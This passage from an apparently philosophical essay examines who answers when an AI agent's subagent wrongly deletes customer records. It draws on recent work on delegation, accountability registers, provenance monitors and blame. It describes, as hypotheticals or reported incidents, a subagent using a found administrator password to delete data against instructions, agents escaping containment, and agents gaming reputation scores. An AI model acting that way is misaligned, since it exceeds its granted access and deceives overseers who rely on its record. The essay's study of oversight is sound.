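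The creating agent is in the driver's position only if it took every reasonable care. It might have removed the subagent's deletion rights, told it only to mark records and given it a copy to work on. If the subagent then found an administrator's password in an old file and deleted the originals, the creating agent, like the driver, would have started something that ended in harm, though it had not judged badly. Shoemaker would count neither as answerable for the harm. Kiener thinks the driver must answer, and could say the same of the agent if it could have obligations.

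The comparison is imperfect because the driver hit the child himself, whereas the deletion depended on another agent's decision. The creating agent started the agent that deleted the records but did not delete them itself. If the regret Williams describes depends on having done the harm oneself, it would fit the creating agent less well than the driver, even if the creating agent could feel it.

### Tracing responsibility through a delegate

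Some philosophers think that people who delegate a task are responsible for its consequences. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they control and understand. A drunk driver can't use her lack of control as an excuse, because she chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, Porter argues, someone who hands a decision to an autonomous system can't excuse herself by saying she no longer controlled it.

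Porter's principle is that the consequences of what a delegate does are as attributable to those who decided to delegate as if they had acted personally. "Attributable" here has Scanlon's meaning rather than Shoemaker's, so people may fairly appraise those who delegated morally for the consequences. Three features of delegation support the principle: the person who delegates starts the task, the delegate takes a human being's place in doing it, and the delegate acts with authorisation. Starting something isn't enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder.

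The principle covers the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system and the developers who set its limits. Whether they are also to blame is a separate question, and Porter is strict about it. In one example, Jacinta's self-driving car hits a child on its way to the supermarket. Even without being negligent, Jacinta may be blameworthy if convenience was too weak a reason to expose other people to the risk.

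The creating agent's relation to its subagent seems to have all three features. But Porter applies the principle only to human beings, because she thought the systems of 2021 weren't moral agents, though she allowed that later ones might be. On her account, the people who built the creating agent or gave it the task would be responsible for the deleted records, and the agent itself would not. Someone who thinks AI agents can now be answerable might want to hold the creating agent responsible too.

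Treating the deletion as though the creating agent had carried it out goes too far when the subagent disobeyed, because the creating agent had decided against deleting anything. Porter partly allows for such cases by saying that human delegates share responsibility when they deliberately exceed their instructions or knowingly do something wrong that they could have refused to do, as when a lawyer evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's behalf. But the person who delegated still keeps a share. For answerability in Shoemaker's sense, it is more accurate to trace the harm back to the decision to delegate and ask about that decision. Under the principle, the creating agent still can't avoid the question by saying that it had no control over the subagent at the time, because it chose to give the subagent that control.

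### Responsibility for accepting another agent's work

Mark Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (7 August 2026) argues in nearly the opposite direction. The paper responds to incidents in which AI agents reportedly escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. It uses Promise Theory, which describes systems whose parts act independently. In this theory, an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and whoever receives something decides whether to accept it. Burgess compares this to throwing a ball, where the catcher decides whether to catch it.

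He calls the resulting rule the Downstream Principle. When a language model recommends an action, agent software that acts on the recommendation is responsible for doing so, however bad the recommendation was. If a tool returns false results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. By the same rule, an agent that creates a subagent is responsible for its own decision to rely on the subagent's report.

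It is fair to criticise an agent for accepting a subagent's false report only if the agent had some means of detecting the error. An agent that repeats a false report about deletions, for example, can't simply blame the subagent if it could have compared the number of deletions with the number it expected.

The principle is less useful for the deletion itself, because the subagent changed the database before it reported anything. The creating agent had nothing to accept or refuse, and the customers had no chance to refuse either. To address this, Burgess makes the AI agent responsible for protecting users and cleaning up harm to third parties, and makes its owner ultimately responsible for the agent.

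Burgess's principle also applies to the subagent, which is responsible for accepting the creating agent's instructions. When the subagent follows a bad rule, both agents therefore have something to explain. Burgess adds that a human clone would be an autonomous agent and not the original's responsibility, which supports treating two agents on one model separately. But he is concerned with causal and legal responsibility. To be answerable, an agent must have been able both to refuse and to see a reason to refuse.

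### Whether the subagent's answerability reduces the creating agent's

If the subagent is answerable for the deletion, the company may be inclined to ask less of the creating agent. People in one of Meier and colleagues' studies divided blame in this way. Compensation does have to be divided, because the customers have lost a certain amount and nobody should pay for it twice. But one agent's explanation doesn't replace the other's. Even if the subagent fully explains why it took Jane and John Smith for one customer, the company still won't know why the subagent had the power to delete either of them.

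The autonomy doctrine in English and American criminal law wouldn't prevent the company from asking the creating agent about its own choices. Under the doctrine, a person's free and intentional act breaks the connection between an earlier person's act and the harm, so Stringer wouldn't be legally liable for Mouzone's death. Blomberg rejects a moral version of the doctrine and holds both Stringer and Omar fully blameworthy. But even someone who accepts the moral version can ask Stringer why he told Omar about the murder.

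The subagent's ability to judge affects what the creating agent has to explain. If the creating agent had used a script, every deletion would have followed from the rule it wrote. A subagent judges unclear cases itself, so the creating agent has to defend its decision to trust the subagent with those cases. If the subagent had made only three mistakes in 10,000 similar records, trusting it might have been reasonable. If the creating agent knew nothing about how the subagent handled such records, it can't defend its trust by pointing out that the subagent is answerable too.

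## What requiring an answer achieves when no blame can follow

Suppose the company asks the creating agent why it trusted the subagent with unclear cases, and the agent has no good reply. An employee in that position might face her colleagues' anger, lose a bonus or feel ashamed, but the agent may suffer no such consequences. One could object that demanding an answer is then pointless, because the agent is no worse off for giving a bad answer than a good one.

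People raise a similar objection about organisations. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They use "accountability" in the institutional sense of reporting to an overseer, not in Shoemaker's sense. They warn that it risks becoming "purely rhetorical" unless someone investigates failures, corrects them and provides redress, the steps the studies addressed least often.

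But a consequence doesn't have to hurt whoever gave the answer. If a surveyor can't defend her report on a bridge, the council may close the bridge, whatever happens to her. The objection shows only that something should depend on the agent's answer.

### What can follow a bad answer

The company could correct the decision by withdrawing the subagent's deletion rights and restoring the 1,200 records from a backup. It could also narrow the creating agent's power to set permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes automating the withdrawal of rights. If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel that agent's access rights and those of the agents further down the chain.

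A developer could change the system for everyone, for example by giving a subagent no tools when its definition lists none. People at the company could also compensate the customers, apologise and explain what went wrong.

The company could take any of these measures without asking the agent a question. It treats the agent as answerable, rather than merely managing it, when the agent's reasons can change what the company does. Suppose the company suspends the agent's power to set permissions, and the agent replies that it had tested the subagent on a copy of 5,000 records and found two errors. If the company checks this and restores the power because the test was a good reason to trust the subagent, the agent's reasons have made a difference. A company that suspends any agent whose subagents lose more than 100 records, and never asks why, is merely managing its agents.

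But an engineer's findings about a faulty brake also affect how she repairs it. The difference is that she only asks what made the brake fail, whereas a company that treats the agent as answerable has to judge whether its reasons are good, and perhaps offer it others. It could point out that some customers have no other proof of purchase, and then see whether the agent sets narrower limits for warranty files, where the same reason applies but nobody has mentioned it. If the agent does, the company has changed its decisions by giving it a reason, but if only a technical block works, the company is again just managing the agent.

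Compensating the customers is different again, since it treats them as people with a claim and takes no view of the agent.

The company may also have to act before it asks for an explanation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an irreversible failure in a critical task lead immediately to termination or a human decision. Acting first is compatible with answerability. A hospital can suspend a surgeon before hearing her account of an operation and still recognize that she has one to give.

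Tomašev and colleagues also suggest consequences that look more like penalties. An agent that accepts a task would put up a financial stake and could lose it if a panel later judged the work inadequate. Its reputation could suffer even if the error was discovered long afterwards, which would help in the variant where a smaller model deletes the records two weeks later. But the agent's owner would presumably provide the money and so bear the loss. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can manipulate its reputation score by accepting only easy tasks.

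### Which goods blame secures

Blame has several functions among people, and some might have no substitute. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks which goods blame secures and whether AI threatens them. She assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems cannot be responsible in what philosophers call the basic desert sense, where people deserve blame just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good.

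Philosophers have ascribed many functions to blame, and Gogoshin reduces them to two. Blame encourages responsible behaviour and so prevents harm, and it gets wrongdoers to deal with what they have done by explaining themselves, apologising and making amends. Both functions help people trust one another and cooperate.

She argues that blame often does these jobs badly. People may follow a rule only because they fear blame, without seeing the reason for the rule. Wrongdoers who are too poor or isolated to make amends are blamed for that as well.

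Her main example of an alternative comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, managers in Toyota's early days blamed individual workers for mistakes and fired them. Workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones. The company later began to treat finding a fault as useful, looked for causes in the whole process, and welcomed what workers knew about it. Its cars became known for quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. These cases are suggestive, but Toyota changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of giving up blame.

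Toyota kept asking its workers questions after it stopped blaming them. It probably asked more, and got better answers because the workers had less reason to lie. The absence of blame can therefore make an answer more useful, which is nearly the opposite of the objection that demanding an answer is pointless without blame. Similarly, when OpenAI trained models to confess, a model could admit to breaking an instruction without losing any reward for its main answer.

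This advantage could be lost if an agent's permissions are narrowed after an honest admission and developers then train later models to avoid such losses. Confessions can likewise become less reliable when developers use them to train bad behaviour away. A company that wants honest answers should keep the reports it uses to find faults separate from the signals it uses in training.

Gogoshin thinks two kinds of security seem at risk when AI agents take over human roles. One is the confidence that others will usually behave well. She thinks people can largely preserve this confidence by measuring how often a system fails, restricting where they use it and refusing to deploy it too early. The other is the confidence that others will hold wrongdoers to account. She regards this as partly an illusion, since an apology may repair little and nobody can demand genuine remorse. People already have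 to make peace with harm done by young children and animals without holding them responsible. She concedes that people may still feel some dissatisfaction.

She proposes that the people with a legitimate stake in a system take control before anyone deploys it. They would need to know what it does and how often it errs, and agree that its role is necessary and serves the public. She leaves open exactly who these people are and what counts as necessary.

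This is a good reason to think prevention and repair are still possible without blame. It is less reassuring for the customer who lost her records and never took part in any such agreement. Even a well-run consent process wouldn't give her someone who owes her an answer, which is the interest Kiener identified. Gogoshin's argument also doesn't support the claim that the creating agent itself is answerable. She describes AI systems as unable to correct themselves or to judge whether their output makes sense, so on her view all the measures directed at the agent would be ways of managing it. Someone who thinks current agents can weigh reasons can accept her account of the goods without accepting that description.

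### What a workable demand needs

Chaturvedi and colleagues take their account of accountability from Mark Bovens, who described it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences may follow. With some adjustment, this account also applies to questioning an agent about the agents it creates.

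Someone must be entitled to ask the agent for an answer. In the customer-records example, the company can question the agent directly, and the customers can question the company. The agent should not be the only one to review the conduct of the subagent it created, because it would be judging the results of its own decision.

The agent's answer must also be judged against a standard that existed before the deletion. For permissions, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on access only to what that part requires. By this standard, a subagent that only has to find duplicates shouldn't be able to delete anything. Without a standard, the agent can defend almost any grant of rights by saying it was faster.

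The creating agent should record what it decides, and why, at the time. By the time anyone asks, the session may have ended, and a reason given afterwards may not be the real one. A reason recorded at the time can also be false, but the agent can't have adapted it to an outcome it hadn't seen. A useful record would include the instructions and permissions the agent chose, the options it rejected, and what it expected to happen.

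Suppose the agent had written that it expected about 2,800 deletions, and at most 3,700, and would stop the subagent at that limit. The subagent actually deleted 4,000 records, of which 1,200 were valid. If its mistakes were spread evenly, stopping it at 3,700 would have saved only about 90 valid records. Pausing after 500 deletions would have worked much better, because about 150 of them would have been mistakes, and a person who checked just 20 at random would almost certainly have found at least one. With the agent's plan on record, the company could ask why it had chosen such a late limit, rather than only whether it had thought about limits at all.

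The last requirement is that what happens next depends on the answer, preferably in a way the company has settled in advance. Otherwise the company may collect explanations that nobody reads.

### Four proposals from 2026

Several recent proposals would produce some of these records. The work by Tomašev and colleagues and by Chaturvedi and colleagues covers delegation and oversight in general. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should record, while a system is running, how each part of it contributes to harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal register of AI agents that would include agents created by other agents.

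| Proposal | What it would record about a decision to create an agent | Who would answer for harm | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Who delegated what to whom, with signed reports on the work | Each party, to whoever delegated the task to it | A proposed framework, with no trial |
| Hu and colleagues | How the new component changes each party's contribution to possible harm | The people and organisations behind the components | Early experiments on predicting failed runs |
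| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Nothing specific to creation so far | A named party at each of four layers | None; a synthesis of earlier work |
| Blycha and colleagues | The creator, the new agent and the limits on its powers | An identified person or company | Simulations under way, without results |

Tomašev and colleagues are particularly concerned with long chains, in which a user's assistant delegates to an agent that delegates to another, until the user can't reasonably check the tenth agent. They therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. Each agent would also check the work of the agent below it and pass a signed report upwards, and it couldn't excuse itself by blaming an agent further down.

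Stopping to ask a person is more convincing than accepting liability, because an agent's acceptance means little unless a person or company takes responsibility for it. From the signed reports, the company would learn that the creating agent delegated the clean-up and how well it thought the subagent had done, but not why it chose unlimited rights.

The register proposed by Blycha and colleagues comes closest to a record of creation. A responsible person would decide in advance whether an agent may create others and, if so, for what purpose, how many, to what depth and with what powers. Software would check each creation against these limits before it went ahead, and would enter the new agent in the register under its creator. No agent could pass on a permission it lacked, or approve a request for wider powers from an agent it had created.

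Blycha and colleagues compare this with an old common-law rule that an agent, in the legal sense, may not delegate her authority without her principal's permission. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. It doesn't cover AI agents, which aren't agents in law, but the reason for it seems stronger when software can create more subagents than anyone could review.

Even so, the register might not have prevented the deletion. The creating agent could delete records itself, so it could have passed on that power without exceeding its own. Unless the company had set a narrower limit for subagents, the software would have approved the creation and recorded it as compliant. The company would still need to ask why the agent had given the subagent all the power it was allowed to give. The limits also don't bind a subagent that someone starts through software outside the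 scheme. Other organisations in the scheme would refuse to deal with it, but that wouldn't protect a database it could already reach.

Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the framework they build from their review. The framework assumes that a person reviews a single output, such as a draft summary for a doctor, before anyone acts on it. An agent may finish an action before there is anything to review. They say that oversight would then have to consist of advance permission, limits on what the agent may do, and a way to undo its actions. They leave extending the framework in this way to future work.

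### Finding the decision to ask about

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of harm in the actual run minus the probability of harm if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised. Suppose runs like the one in the customer-records example lose more than 1,000 valid records 60% of the time, but would do so only 5% of the time if the manager hadn't let the agent set permissions. The manager's contribution is then 55 percentage points. She bears responsibility for it only if a reasonably informed person in her job could have foreseen the harm. This objective standard stops people from avoiding responsibility by keeping themselves ignorant.

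Like the reruns of a decision, this comparison can miss a contribution when either of two causes would have been enough. If the broad permissions and a faulty deletion tool would each have destroyed the records on its own, the comparison gives each party a contribution of zero. Hu and colleagues assign any leftover responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't, which seems wrong if two people were both careless.

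In their account, only human parties bear responsibility, and an agent's decisions count towards the share of whoever developed, deployed or maintained it. Someone who thinks agents can be answerable could use the same comparison to find which of the creating agent's decisions made a difference, and ask the agent about them.

The experiments so far are more modest. Hu and colleagues trained monitors on step-by-step records from four sets of agent tasks, and the monitors did much better than chance at predicting which runs would fail. In tasks on websites, one monitor gave a failure risk of about 86% to runs in which the agent returned to the homepage early, and about 9% to runs in which it backtracked productively. Some warnings came about a quarter of the way through a run, early enough to pause an agent before it did lasting damage.

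A monitor can predict a failure without identifying who caused it. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that typed an unsuitable search term, which they trace to a developer who hadn't specified the limits of a search skill. Their monitor showed only that such searches often come before failures, and the developer's role is their own interpretation. A similar monitor might have alerted the company that its subagent was deleting too much, but it couldn't have shown whether to question the subagent's judgment or the creating agent's instructions. To find out, the company would have to rerun the task with one of them changed.

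Uncertainty about the cause matters less when the company is asking for explanations than when it is assigning blame. If it blames the wrong agent or manager, it treats someone unjustly or corrects the wrong fault. Asking both agents to explain their own decisions does little harm even if one of the questions is unnecessary, provided the company doesn't take an apology as proof of a mistake.

### People who hide behind an agent's answer

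An agent that answers fluently could make it easier for people to avoid answering. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe how a person affected by a generative system deals with the system first, while the people responsible become less visible. The system then seems responsive even though nobody has accepted responsibility. Tollon had a similar worry about explanations given by machines.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument, but most customers who receive a poor explanation never go to a tribunal.

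Someone who still wants agents to answer for their choices can reply that the agent and the company made different decisions. The creating agent can be asked why it gave this subagent unlimited rights. The company has to explain why it let an agent grant such rights, what limits it set and who was supposed to check. Even a perfect answer to one question would leave the other open. If the agent explains that it expected few errors, the customers still don't know why that expectation was enough to put their records at risk.

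This reply is right about what each party should explain, but it doesn't ensure that both will. A customer who receives two pages of detailed reasons from an agent may not notice that the company hasn't explained its own choices. The company can also reduce what it has to explain by letting the agent decide more. If managers let an agent set all the permissions, they have to defend only that one decision instead of many. The more a company delegates, the more evidence it needs that the agent can be trusted with those decisions, but "we trusted the system" may sound like an adequate defence of delegating them.

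Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has some control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which people with little control over an automated system absorb the liability for it. An employee who receives hundreds of approval requests a day may start to accept them without reading them. Blycha and colleagues would limit how many requests a group of agents can send, and suspend the creation of new agents if the group exceeded the limit. They admit that their system would record a careless approval and attribute it to whoever gave it, but wouldn't prevent it.

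Public bodies face a stricter version of the problem. Blycha and colleagues note that when a law gives a power to a particular officer, an output that no authorised officer adopted may not legally be a decision. If an AI agent starts a subagent that cancels someone's benefit, the agency can't answer that person's challenge by producing the agents' reasons, however good they are. An officer has to be able to explain why the benefit should stop, and to restore it if the officer can't.
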